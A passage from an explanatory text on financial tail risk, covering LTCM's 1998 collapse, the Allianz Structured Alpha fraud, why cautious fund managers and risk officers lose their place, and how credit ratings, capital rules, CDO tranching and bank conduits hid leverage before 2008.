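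LTCM's partners had expected other traders to buy when price differences widened, but most sold to limit their losses. Some had reached their banks' risk limits, and managers of other hedge funds feared that their investors would leave if losses went much beyond 15 percent. LTCM had required its own investors to commit their money for at least three years, but this did not protect it from the banks on the other side of its trades.

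On September 2, Meriwether wrote to investors to report the August loss and invite them to invest more. The letter was on the internet within minutes. That day, the price of "hurricane bonds", which pass insurers' hurricane losses on to investors, fell by 20 percent. Hurricanes had not become more likely, but traders knew or believed that LTCM owned some of the bonds. Banks that had bought options from LTCM now had a reason to value them as highly as they plausibly could, because a higher value entitled them to more collateral before the fund failed. The options cost LTCM about $1 billion in September, nearly half of its losses that month.

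The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a default by LTCM would set off a rush of sales that could freeze some markets. LTCM estimated that its 17 largest counterparties might lose $3 billion to $5 billion in total. On September 23, a group led by Warren Buffett offered to buy out the owners for $250 million and add $3.75 billion in capital, but the offer lapsed, reportedly for legal reasons. That evening, fourteen banks and brokers agreed to invest $3.625 billion for 90 percent of the fund. The Federal Reserve hosted the talks but did not lend any money.

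The old investors' remaining stake was worth about $400 million. Someone who invested a dollar in 1994 and left everything in the fund now had about 24 cents. Investors who got money back at the end of 1997 did much better. If LTCM had returned the same share to everyone, an investor would have received $1.02 for each original dollar and kept a stake worth 15 cents. The total of $1.17 is a gain of about 3.5 percent a year, slightly less than the cautious investor earns in the running example.

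The new owners sold LTCM's positions slowly and recovered their $3.6 billion by the end of 1999. LTCM had bet that the premium on Royal Dutch shares would shrink. The premium at times exceeded 17 percent during the crisis and vanished in the spring of 2001, but LTCM could not hold the trade that long.

### Whether crowding deepened the loss

MacKenzie argues that imitation had created a "superportfolio" of overlapping trades, so when one holder sold, prices moved against the others. A general flight to safety would also have hurt LTCM, so MacKenzie looked for cases where the two explanations predict different price movements.

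The swap spread, the amount by which the fixed rate on swaps exceeds the yield on government bonds, is one such case. A flight to safety should widen it in every market. Forced sales by LTCM and its imitators should widen it most in markets where they had bet that it would narrow, and hold it down where they had bet that it would widen.

| Country | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 |
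|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrower | 0.41 points | 0.64 points |
| United Kingdom | Narrower | 0.52 points | 0.92 points |
| France | Wider | 0.17 points | 0.23 points |
| Japan | No overall bet | 0.34 points | 0.41 points |

The pattern fits the crowding explanation, although the contrast is smaller in relative terms, since the French spread rose by 35 percent and the American one by 56 percent. Option prices also fit it. Implied volatility rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points for the five indexes on which LTCM had sold options, compared with 4.7 points for the Japanese index, on which it had sold none.

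MacKenzie also compares 1998 with September 2001, when the terrorist attacks caused another flight to safety. Interviewees estimated that other firms may have had only a tenth as much capital in trades like LTCM's as they had in 1998. Meriwether's next fund, JWM Partners, held a similar but much smaller portfolio than LTCM's, with less leverage, and roughly broke even that month.

This is reasonably good but incomplete evidence that crowding mattered. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so MacKenzie used LTCM's own positions as a stand-in, and the price data came from JWM Partners. MacKenzie acknowledges that traders who expected LTCM to fail and sold what it owned would have produced the same pattern, so we cannot tell from the data how much of the loss came from imitators and how much from the run on LTCM itself.

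### False reports and an honest warning

Investors in Allianz's Structured Alpha funds received false information about the funds' risk. Allianz Global Investors U.S., part of the German insurer Allianz, sold the funds, which used a complex options strategy, to about 114 institutions, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers. After the funds lost billions of dollars in the market crash of March 2020, the SEC (2022) charged the company and three managers with concealing the strategy's "immense downside risks". According to the SEC (2025), the managers had altered reports to investors, who put in about $11 billion and paid more than $550 million in fees. The SEC obtained final judgments against all three managers in November 2025.

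The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Portfolio Managers and Allianz Global Investors U.S. Charged* announced in May 2022 that the company had agreed to plead guilty to securities fraud. It paid more than $3 billion in restitution and a criminal fine of about $2.3 billion, according to a prosecutors' statement in Markets Media's *Allianz Global Investors US’ CIO Guilty of Fraud* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Ex-Allianz Fund Manager Avoids Jail Over $3 Billion Collapse* (2024) puts investors' losses at $3.2 billion, while Cyprus Mail's *Former Allianz employee spared prison time over 7 billion funds collapse* (2024) puts them at $7 billion. The higher figure may include losses that the restitution did not cover.

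The lead manager, Gregoire Tournant, pleaded guilty in June 2024 and received 18 months of home confinement. He also gave up $17.5 million, including bonuses that the fraud had inflated. LTCM's partners appear to have misjudged their risk, whereas Tournant hid his from investors and profited from doing so. The case shows a limit to the transparency that Foster and Young recommend, because risk reports protect investors only if someone other than the manager can check them.

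Credit Suisse, by contrast, had warned in the offering documents for its XIV notes that the notes could lose all their value, yet investors kept buying them until the collapse in February 2018. Some buyers may have understood the warning and planned to hold the notes for only a few days, while others may have given more weight to years of rising prices. If the investors' allegations about the bank's hedging are true, even a careful reader could not have learned the full risk from the documents.

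### What failed funds cannot show

These funds are well known because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often tail sellers outgrow cautious rivals. Suppose crashes in the running example came in 1 percent of years instead of 5. Tail selling would then grow 6.6 percent a year over the long run, against the cautious investor's 4 percent. About 96 of a thousand independent tail sellers would still crash within ten years, compared with about 400 at the original rate. In both cases, historians would find many funds that collapsed after years of gains, and the individual stories would look much the same.

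LTCM's history shows that the steps of the argument can happen, including imitation, lenient credit and forced sales. To know how common they are, researchers would have to study similar funds that did not fail. Few people remember the other highly leveraged funds of the period, but according to the President's Working Group, at least ten hedge funds with more than $100 million in capital had leverage above 10 in September 1998.

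A better study would start with every fund open on a given date and classify each one by its holdings before anyone knew the results. Classifying them afterwards would make funds that sold protection against rare, large losses look cautious if they were lucky and no such loss occurred. Researchers would then track the returns, assets and new money of all the funds, including those that closed, through at least one major shock.

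Researchers can also study a type of trade instead of the funds that used it. Duarte, Longstaff and Yu did this for five common kinds of bond arbitrage, including swap-spread trades, to find out whether the trades usually earn small gains but occasionally lose heavily. This approach avoids choosing cases by outcome, but it measures only the trades' risk and return, not how much money and how many imitators they attract. A full comparison would also need data on the profits that cautious firms gave up by refusing to deal with LTCM, and on the careers of managers who lost their jobs for similar caution.

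## How cautious fund managers and bankers lose their place before the losses come

Managers who avoid tail risk can lose their clients or their jobs years before that risk costs anyone money. In the running example, this happens in four steps.

1. The cautious manager earns 4 percent a year, while rivals who sell tail risk earn 8 percent.
2. Clients, or the manager's own board, compare the two results.
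3. Clients move their money to the rivals, or the board appoints someone who promises to keep up with them.
4. The rivals crash later, when the cautious manager has little money left to protect.

Suppose clients dismiss anyone who trails for three years in a row, and a crash would hit all the rivals at once. If the chance of a crash is 5 percent each year, the chance that none comes within those three years is 0.95^3, or 86 percent.

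### Comparison with rivals

In August 2005, Rajan told a Federal Reserve symposium in Jackson Hole that changes in finance had given managers new reasons to take risks. Bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s earned mostly fixed salaries and faced little competition. They gained little from risk, and depositors might run from a badly managed bank, so the managers were extremely conservative. Investment managers now earn more when they beat competitors and when their funds grow. Rajan thought the changes had done more good than harm, because the old system was inefficient and gave customers little choice.

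New managers with small funds have the most to gain from hidden tail risk. Even a strategy that is sure to collapse eventually can suit them, because good early returns attract money and they lose few future fees if a small fund fails. Established managers are more likely to herd. Clients usually dismiss them only for doing much worse than a benchmark such as the S&P 500, so these managers buy the stocks in the benchmark even if they suspect the stocks are overpriced. Herding pushes prices away from what the assets are worth, which increases the chance of the sudden falls that tail sellers bet against.

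Low interest rates also reduce what a manager earns by being cautious. Many hedge funds charge 20 percent of all returns above zero. If Treasury bills yield 5 percent, a manager who holds nothing else still collects 1 percent of the fund's assets. If they yield 1 percent, the fee drops to 0.2 percent.

The temptation exists even in funds that customers consider riskless. Rajan recounts that in the early 1990s some American money market funds used risky derivatives to raise their returns. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly in 1994, several came close to losing customers' money, and their parent companies had to bail some of them out.

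### Why clients leave when expected returns are highest

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explain why clients often leave a manager whose unpopular investments have simply become cheaper, even though the investments now offer a higher expected return. Their article appeared a year and a half before LTCM failed and describes funds much like it, which bet that a wrong price will correct itself.

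In one of their examples, rescaled here, an asset is certain to be worth $100 in the end. Frightened traders have pushed its price down to $90, and specialist funds have put all their money into it. Then the traders grow more frightened, and the price falls to $76.36. The funds lose 15 percent, and their clients withdraw another 3 percent of the original money. The funds have to sell about 4 percent of their holdings, even though a buyer at the new price will gain 31 percent, up from 11 percent at the old one. If clients had topped the funds up to their original size, the price would have fallen only to $80.

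The clients in this model are rational. A fund may have lost money by chance, because other traders' mistake got worse, or because its manager has little skill. Clients who knew the manager was skilled would stay, because they would expect higher returns after the loss. But clients who don't understand the strategy have to treat the loss as partly a sign of low skill, and they should react more strongly the more managers differ in skill.

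Shleifer and Vishny argue that managers can be forced out of losing positions even if clients take time to leave and a diversified fund rarely loses on everything at once. They say that lenders usually demand repayment immediately, and that a manager's own boss may close a position before anyone knows how it will turn out. A fund can forbid early withdrawals, as LTCM did, but its clients then risk being stuck with a bad manager. *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* estimates from a model fitted to hedge fund data that such lockups reduce the problem without removing it. The average manager who opens a fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation, compared with 0.80 among those who survive a year.

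The same reasoning applies to a manager who holds cash during a boom, because holding cash is also a bet that others are mistaken. If overpriced shares keep rising, this manager falls further behind just as caution becomes more valuable. But clients also leave reckless funds after a loss, so although the model explains why clients withdraw at the wrong time, it gives no reason to think that withdrawals favor tail sellers overall.

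### When skilled managers take tail risk too

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients know nothing about how managers invest. *Capital immobility and the reach for yield* (Moreira, 2019) assumes that clients understand that managers can hide tail risk, and judge returns accordingly. Some managers in this model are skilled, while others, the opportunists, have no good investments. Clients can see a fund's returns and ordinary ups and downs, but not its exposure to a rare loss.

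Suppose a skilled manager can beat the market by 5 percent a year without tail risk, and an opportunist can match that in calm years by taking tail risk. Clients then can't tell the two apart in calm years, so no money moves to the better manager. The skilled manager can respond by taking tail risk too. In Moreira's example, this lowers the manager's true average advantage from 5 to 4 percent but raises the calm-year advantage to 7 percent, so clients can tell the two managers apart again.

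Managers with poor reputations take the most tail risk because their clients are close to leaving. This includes skilled managers, who have the most to lose if their funds close. Competition can therefore push cautious managers to take tail risk, as well as replace them with others who do.

Moreira's main result is that money reaches skilled managers eventually, but slowly. This is milder than the claim that money flows to tail sellers. With numbers chosen for illustration, the gap between the money a skilled manager has and the amount clients would provide if they were certain of the skill closes by 13 percent a year, so half of it disappears in about five years. If clients could see tail risk, the gap would close by 25 percent a year, and half would disappear in about two and a half years.

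Moreira finds some support for the model in Marcin Kacperczyk and Philipp Schnabl's study of money market funds during the 2007–2009 crisis. The funds whose clients reacted most strongly to returns also took the most tail risk. This fits the model, but it would also be consistent with clients expecting the government to rescue the funds.

Clients sometimes reward caution after a crash. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager who bet against subprime mortgages before 2008, attracted large sums afterwards. *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps* (Di Maggio, 2015) shows that managers may sell disaster insurance even if they expect such a reward for avoiding it. Protection costs money in every calm year and damages the manager's reputation immediately, while the reward may come too late. If clients pull their money out of every fund during a crash, the cautious manager gets no reward.

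### Tony Dye and the technology boom

Tony Dye was the chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, one of the four firms that dominated British pension fund management, and in the mid-1990s he was responsible for more than £60 billion. According to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008), he began warning that shares were too expensive in 1995, when the FTSE 100 index of large British companies was approaching 4,000. By 1996 he was moving large amounts of clients' money into cash, and in the following years he avoided the internet stocks that were driving the market up. In 1999 Phillips & Drew ranked 66th of 67 British institutional managers and was rapidly losing clients.

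The firm could not easily change course. Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, points out that it would have lost all credibility by buying technology stocks after such public warnings. Dye left in February or March 2000, and within weeks share prices began a three-year fall. Daley (2007), in *'Dr Doom' Tony Dye to wind up hedge fund*, reports that Dye's old funds then shot from the bottom of the performance tables to the top.

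Accounts of Dye's departure differ. The Independent reported that Phillips & Drew sacked him. In *Cold comfort for Dr Doom*, Marshall quotes the firm's chairman as saying Dye had recognized that it was time to give others a chance. Dye told Coggan that the departure was "partly voluntary, and partly I was pushed out" by a new man who wanted younger people in charge. The firm was also merging with another investment firm at the time, so poor results may not have been the only reason he left.

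Dye's warning looks much better over the whole period than it did in the late 1990s. The FTSE 100 rose to almost 7,000 at the end of 1999 and fell to about 3,300 in March 2003, lower than when he first called it too expensive. Clients who left in 1999 had already missed gains because of his caution, and they no longer had its protection when the market fell.

Dye's record also supports a less flattering view. Former colleagues told Marshall that he became pessimistic too soon, around 1994, and would not change his mind when the market rose. One thought that being right about the 1987 crash had convinced him he was always right. In early 1998, he wrote a newspaper article asking whether Western authorities had secretly intervened to keep share prices from falling.

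Dye's later hedge fund, Contra, opened in March 2001. By the end of 2004 it had gained 32.8 percent, or nearly 8 percent a year. Dye then positioned it for another downturn, but shares kept rising. By January 2007, when illness forced him to wind it up, the fund's assets had fallen from roughly $400 million to $70 million. He died in March 2008, about six months before the worst of the next crash.

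### Why being early looks like being wrong

Clients in 1999 could not tell from Dye's results whether he was early or wrong, because both produce the same record until prices fall. Years without a crash are also weak evidence. Suppose a client of the cautious manager in the running example starts out undecided between two views. The manager says the rivals have a 5 percent chance of crashing each year, and the rivals say it is 1 percent. After four years without a crash, the probability that the manager is right is

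0.95^4 / (0.95^4 + 0.99^4) = 46 percent.

By then the rivals' clients are 16 percent richer. After ten years the probability is still 40 percent, but the rivals' clients are 46 percent richer. The cost of caution grows much faster than the evidence against caution, so a client who looks only at returns will tend to overreact.

Clients can't judge a pessimist by waiting for a crash, because someone who always predicts one will eventually be right. To tell whether a pessimist is early or wrong, clients have to examine the reasons for the warning, such as how high share prices are compared with companies' profits. This takes knowledge that most clients hire a manager to provide.

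Dye's case, like LTCM's, is famous because of how it ended, so it can't show how often dismissed pessimists turn out to be right.

### Risk officers at HBOS and Lehman Brothers

In banks, the person who urges caution is often a risk officer. Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that needed a government-backed rescue in 2008. He told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the bank it was growing too fast, and that he lost his job in 2004 as a result. HBOS had commissioned the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his allegations, and KPMG rejected them.

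Whatever the reason for Moore's dismissal, Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in its 2013 report on HBOS that the bank's risk officers had low status compared with its lending divisions. Successive risk directors had little experience managing risk and knew that their chances of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank, so they had good reason to avoid conflict with the people who ran lending.

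Managers at Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed in September 2008, repeatedly exceeded or raised the firm's own risk limits as they pursued rapid growth. Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, documented this in a 2010 report but considered the decisions to be within the business judgment that the law allows. In 2007 Lehman moved its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, to a post dealing with government regulators. She later told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that senior management had been pushing too hard.

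Official inquiries look only at banks that failed, but Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, compared large American banking groups whether or not they failed. They scored each group on the strength and independence of its risk management, using facts such as whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Groups with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, less tail risk and better stock returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less tail risk and a higher return on assets the next year.

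These results suggest that strong risk officers can make a bank safer, although a cautious board may choose both a strong risk officer and safer loans. They also count against the strongest version of the selection argument, because banks with strong controls were still in business in 2006 after a long boom. But the 1995 to 2010 average includes the crisis, so we can't use it to determine whether these banks fell behind during the boom.

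### Bad incentives or mistaken belief

Banks could have taken too much risk before 2008 even if competition had never punished caution. Bankers may have known about the risk but expected others to bear the losses, or they may have sincerely thought the risk was small. How they handled their own money helps to distinguish these explanations.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, studied the chief executives of 95 American banks and other lenders. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay. Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse in the crisis, whereas they should have done better if bad incentives explained it. Where the chief executive's potential gain or loss from the share price was one standard deviation larger, the bank's stock return was 9.6 percentage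 points lower in 2007–2008 and its return on equity was 10.5 points lower in 2008.

Banks that gave their chief executives larger cash bonuses and more stock options did not perform worse, and the chief executives did not sell their shares ahead of the crisis. This suggests that they misjudged the risks rather than knowingly gambled with other people's money. But it does not prove that pay was harmless. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated in *The Wages of Failure* that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008. Executives can therefore lose a fortune on the shares they still hold and remain rich from the money they took out earlier.

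Fahlenbrach and Stulz also mention an explanation that fits the selection argument. If investors cared mainly about short-term results, chief executives may have feared losing their jobs unless their banks grew aggressively, for example by packaging more subprime mortgages into securities. Owning a lot of their bank's stock would not have protected them from that pressure. The study doesn't test this explanation.

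Chief executives may have known less than the people who handled the mortgages, so Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, studied the home purchases of mid-level managers who bought and sold mortgage securities. They took names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced the purchases through public records. They compared the managers with stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and lawyers who did not specialize in real estate.

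In 2004–2006, the managers bought second homes and moved to more expensive ones. If they had expected a crash, they should have sold homes, or at least avoided buying more. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the other two groups. The difference was larger in Southern California, where the bubble was more extreme, than around New York. Managers whose firms' share prices did poorly in the crisis fared particularly badly.

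This is good but not conclusive evidence that most of these managers did not see the crash coming. Cheng and colleagues could not check whether the managers had offset the risk with other investments, such as bets against housing stocks. The managers were also not subprime borrowers, so their home purchases may not reflect what they thought of subprime loans.

Mistaken belief and selection can both be part of the explanation. Like Alchian's travelers, the managers who rose during the boom need not have known why they were succeeding. If firms promoted the people who sold the most mortgage securities, they would have promoted optimists, who would then have bought second homes. To test this, researchers would need to know whether pessimists left or missed promotions more often than optimists in the same firms. Data on home purchases can't show that.

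Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2015) found in *Yesterday's Heroes* that riskier financial firms paid their executives more than other firms of the same size. They argue that risk can lead to higher pay, because executives who must hold shares in a risky firm want extra pay for bearing that risk. The link remained when they measured risk by how much a firm's share price had moved many years before it set the pay. This weakens the simplest argument that high pay caused the risk, but it doesn't rule out that pay also encouraged risk.

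There is some direct evidence from mutual funds that short-term pay encourages risk-taking. In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Asset Managers*, Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino (2026) studied 1,573 funds from 2001 to 2010 whose managers earned a bonus for good returns. For three-quarters of these funds, good returns meant beating a market benchmark. When bonuses in this group depended more on current returns, managers moved further from the benchmark. The effect was modest, and it almost vanished when managers had a lot to gain from future fees. Grégoire and Sotes-Paladino measured visible ups and downs in returns, though, so future fees may do less to discourage risks that clients can't see.

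*The Stock Market and Bank Risk-Taking*, by Antonio Falato and David Scharfstein, comes closest to testing whether outside investors push banks toward risk. Falato and Scharfstein followed private banks that became public, either by listing their shares or because a listed company bought them. Banks that already plan to take more risk may go public to fund it, so comparing the same banks before and after could mislead. They therefore compared these banks with others that tried to go public but failed for reasons that seem unrelated to their plans.

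The banks that went public increased their risk more than the banks that tried to go public and failed. Falato and Scharfstein attribute the difference to pressure to raise short-term earnings and share prices. Their finding supports the first three steps of the selection argument better than the other studies do, because the change in risk followed a change in who was judging the results. Executives could have been responding to how they were paid as well as to fear of dismissal, so selection and bad incentives together explain the finding better than mistaken belief alone.

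## Credit ratings, capital rules and bank leverage before 2008

Outside investors can read a bank's profits every quarter, but they can't easily see the risks behind them. Before 2008 they relied heavily on two official measures, the credit ratings of a bank's assets and the capital ratio of the bank as a whole. Neither measure distinguished losses that come at random times from losses that come together in a recession. A bank could therefore earn more by taking on recession risk while its ratings and capital ratio looked as good as a cautious rival's.

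### What a rating leaves out

A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to default, or of how much lenders should expect to lose. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) points out that a rating does not show whether default is more likely in good times or bad. A catastrophe bond defaults after a hurricane or an earthquake, which can happen in either. Another security might default only if the stock market falls below a certain level. The two can have the same chance of default and the same rating, but the second loses money when investors' other holdings are falling too. Investors who understand this will demand a higher yield to hold it.

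The omission matters more because regulators built ratings into their rules on bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. Under the Basel accords, the international agreements on bank regulation, a bank multiplies the value of each asset by a risk weight and must hold capital of at least 8 percent of the total. From 2001, American regulators set the weights for mortgage-backed and similar securities by their ratings. *Ratings-Based Regulation and Systematic Risk Incentives* (Iannotta, Pennacchi and Santos, 2018) lists the weights as 20 percent for the top grades (AAA to AA−), 50 percent for A grades, 100 percent for BBB grades and 200 percent for BB grades.

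Suppose a bank borrows at 4 percent to buy $100 of a security that yields 4.3 percent. It holds the minimum capital and has no other costs. The table shows its results at risk weights of 100 percent and 20 percent. The last column replaces the security with one that has the same rating but yields 4.6 percent because it is more likely to default in a recession.

| | 100% weight, 4.3% yield | 20% weight, 4.3% yield | 20% weight, 4.6% yield |
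|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $8.00 | $1.60 | $1.60 |
| Borrowed money | $92.00 | $98.40 | $98.40 |
| Profit after interest | $0.62 | $0.36 | $0.66 |
| Return on equity | 7.8% | 22.8% | 41.5% |
| Loss that uses up the capital | 8% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The asset is the same in the first two columns, but the lower weight nearly triples the return on equity and cuts the loss the bank can survive by four-fifths. If the security lost 5 percent of its value, the first bank would still have $3 of capital, while the second would owe $3.40 more than it owned.

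The low weight also increases the reward for taking unmeasured risk. An extra 0.3 percentage points of yield adds less than 4 points to the return on equity at a 100 percent weight, but almost 19 points at a 20 percent weight. Iannotta and colleagues cite research showing that, before the crisis, AAA securities made from pools of other debt yielded about 0.3 points more than AAA corporate bonds.

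Regulatory arbitrage means choosing holdings or structures that lower the officially measured risk more than they lower the actual risk. The bank in the last column has done this, perhaps unintentionally, since its managers may simply have bought the highest-yielding AAA security on offer. Shareholders who compare banks by return on equity will still conclude that it is the best run of the three.

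### Making AAA securities out of risky loans

Very few companies are safe enough for an AAA rating, so banks created most of the AAA securities they sold. They pooled many loans or bonds and divided the income into tranches, which are claims that take losses in a fixed order. The most junior tranche loses money first, and the senior tranche loses money only after all the junior tranches are wiped out.

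Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds that each have a 10 percent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pay $1. The junior tranche pays $1 only if neither bond defaults. The senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails 19 percent of the time and the senior tranche 1 percent. With three such bonds, the safest of three tranches fails 0.1 percent of the time.

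This safety depends on the bonds not defaulting together. Suppose a recession comes in one year out of ten, and each bond has a 55 percent chance of default in a recession and a 5 percent chance otherwise. Each bond still defaults 10 percent of the time overall. But the chance that both default is now

0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25 percent,

more than three times the figure for independent bonds. The junior tranche becomes slightly safer, since it fails 16.8 percent of the time instead of 19, so the correlation has moved risk from the junior tranche to the senior one.

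Pooling and tranching the bonds also concentrates the senior tranche's losses in recessions. Recessions account for 55 percent of a single bond's defaults but 93 percent of the senior tranche's. With hundreds of bonds in the pool, individual bad luck averages out almost completely, so about 5 percent of the bonds default in an ordinary year and 55 percent in a recession. A tranche that starts to lose money when a fifth of the bonds default will then be hit in every recession and almost never otherwise. Its owner is a tail seller who has in effect sold insurance against a recession, perhaps without knowing it.

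Banks often pooled the middle tranches of many earlier pools and divided them again. The new tranches were a kind of collateralized debt obligation (CDO), the general name for tranches of pooled debt. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5 percent chance of default over five years, and a defaulted bond still paid half its value. In each pool, the middle tranche, which took the losses between 6 and 12 percent, earned the lowest investment-grade rating. When they pooled these 40 middle tranches and divided them in the same way, the new middle tranche earned an AAA rating.

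Small errors in the estimated chance of default can greatly reduce the value of such a security. If the bonds' true chance of default is 7.5 percent instead of 5, the second-round AAA tranche deserves only the lowest investment grade. If it is 10 percent, the tranche loses half of its expected payoff, while the senior tranche of an original pool loses 0.01 percent. The simulation also assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated, which would not hold if house prices fell nationwide. By 2006, other structured securities backed 55 percent of CDOs by value, up from 2.6 percent in 1998.

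When American house prices fell, these securities failed together. Rating agencies downgraded to junk 27 of 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that Merrill Lynch had underwritten in 2007. An index of BBB-rated subprime mortgage securities, from which these CDOs were usually built, fell from 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

### Conduits that kept the risk inside the bank

Securitization was supposed to move risk from banks to outside investors, which would justify lower capital requirements. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied a form of securitization that lowered banks' capital requirements but left the risk with the banks.

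A conduit is a separate company that a bank sets up to hold loans and securities. Conduits typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and paid for them with commercial paper, debt that came due within about a month, so they had to keep selling new paper to pay off the old. Money market funds bought the paper because the sponsoring bank promised to pay if the conduit could not.

The capital requirement depended on the wording of this promise. A credit guarantee covered all losses, so American regulators required as much capital as if the bank held the assets itself. A liquidity guarantee in theory covered only a temporary shortage of cash, because the bank owed nothing if the assets were already in default. Regulators required no capital for it at first and, from 2004, a tenth of the normal amount. Banks wrote the contracts so that the assets counted as in default only after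 a slow-moving figure, such as the share of overdue loans, crossed a threshold. The paper came due within weeks, so investors could almost always get their money back before then. The liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee.

Acharya and colleagues estimate that a conduit earned its bank about 10 cents a year per $100 of assets. Holding the full $8 of capital against those assets would have cost the bank about 40 cents a year more than using borrowed money, leaving a net loss of 30 cents. With a tenth of that capital, the extra cost was 4 cents and the bank gained 6 cents. On these rough figures, the business was profitable only because of the capital rule.

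The market's growth also tracked the capital rules. It stopped in late 2001, when the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles, led American authorities to review conduits. It resumed after regulators confirmed the lenient treatment in July 2004. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against conduit assets, and no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit.

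Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees. The study found no such link for paper with credit guarantees, which carried the same risk but saved no capital. This difference is the study's best evidence that banks wanted the lower capital requirement, because a bank that only wanted the assets would have had no reason to prefer one guarantee over the other.

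The run began on August 9, 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Buyers of commercial paper refused to renew it, and the market shrank from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Yet investors with a credit or liquidity guarantee got all their money back, and only 2.5 percent of all conduit paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. The banks took the rest of the losses. Few banks published their actual loss rates, so Acharya and colleagues assumed that the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value, which would put the banks' losses between $68 billion and $204 billion.

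### How much banks had borrowed

Conduits were one of several ways for banks to hold more assets without appearing to need more capital. The study's data for six of the largest conduit sponsors at the start of 2007 show the difference between the ratio that regulators watched and simple leverage. Tier 1 capital, the core of a bank's regulatory capital, is mostly shareholders' equity.

| Bank | Tier 1 capital / risk-weighted assets | Total assets per dollar of Tier 1 capital | Conduit paper per dollar of Tier 1 capital |
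|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 8.6% | $16 | $0.50 |
| Citigroup | 8.6% | $21 | $1.02 |
| HSBC | 9.4% | $21 | $0.45 |
| ABN Amro | 8.5% | $42 | $2.20 |
| Barclays | 7.7% | $43 | $0.73 |
| Deutsche Bank | 8.5% | $67 | $1.25 |

Bank of America and Deutsche Bank looked almost equally safe by the regulatory ratio, but Deutsche Bank would have used up its Tier 1 capital by losing 1.5 percent of its assets, compared with 6 percent for Bank of America. Part of this gap comes from accounting, since European rules count derivatives in a way that makes total assets look larger. But Barclays had twice the leverage of HSBC, even though both are British.

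Across the whole sample, total assets rose from 1.8 times risk-weighted assets in 2000 to 2.2 times in 2006. A requirement of 8 percent of risk-weighted assets therefore fell from about 4.4 percent of total assets to 3.6 percent, although the rule had not changed.

American investment banks had more lenient rules. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that by 2007 the five largest had as much as $40 in assets for every dollar of capital. Goldman Sachs had already borrowed almost as heavily in 1998. Investors could borrow even more against individual securities. Thurner and colleagues report that in 2006 a buyer of AAA mortgage securities could hold $60 of them for each dollar of the buyer's own money, so a price drop of less than 2 percent would wipe out that money.

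### Whether high bank profits came from skill

Haldane, Brennan and Madouros (2010) argued in *What is the contribution of the financial sector* that much of finance's "productivity miracle" was a reward for taking more risk. Official statistics showed finance producing a growing share of national output since the 1980s with a shrinking share of labor and capital. This seemed to support the view of bankers and many economists that the industry's profits were a sign of talent and innovation.

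Their analysis breaks down the return on equity, which can be written as

return on equity = (profit / assets) × (assets / equity).

A bank that earns 0.5 percent on its assets with leverage of 20 reports a return on equity of 10 percent. It can reach 20 percent by doubling either its profit per dollar of assets or its leverage. Only the higher profit per dollar could be a sign of skill, and it may instead come from taking on tail risk. Haldane and colleagues name three sources of the excess returns: leverage, higher trading profits, and investments in deep out-of-the-money options, which pay out only after an extreme price move. Holding the AAA tranches was much like selling such options.

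British banks' return on tangible equity fell from more than 25 percent in 2006 to −29 percent in 2008, according to VoxEU. One year at each of these rates turns a dollar of equity into about 89 cents. A severe recession would hurt even a skilled bank, so the fall alone does not prove that the earlier profits were entirely compensation for risk. But 2006 was a poor year for judging the bankers' skill.

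### Choosing the riskiest asset within a grade

If banks seek risk that ratings miss, they should prefer the assets with the highest yields for their rating. To test this, Iannotta and colleagues first checked whether investors earn higher yields for taking such risk, using 3,924 bonds that 620 companies issued between 1999 and 2010. They used each company's share price and accounts to estimate its "debt beta", a measure of how strongly the value of its debt moves with the stock market.

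Among bonds with the same rating, those with higher debt betas had higher yields. A debt beta one standard deviation higher added 0.14 percentage points to the yield, almost as much as a rating one notch lower. The part of a company's risk that was unrelated to the market made no difference to yields among bonds with the same rating, which suggests that ratings already reflected it.

They also found that, among 165 American banking groups, those with less capital chose loans that moved more with the market and yielded more than other loans with the same rating. When a bank's capital ratio was one standard deviation lower, about 2 percent of assets, its loans had roughly 14 percent more market risk and yielded about 0.05 percentage points more.

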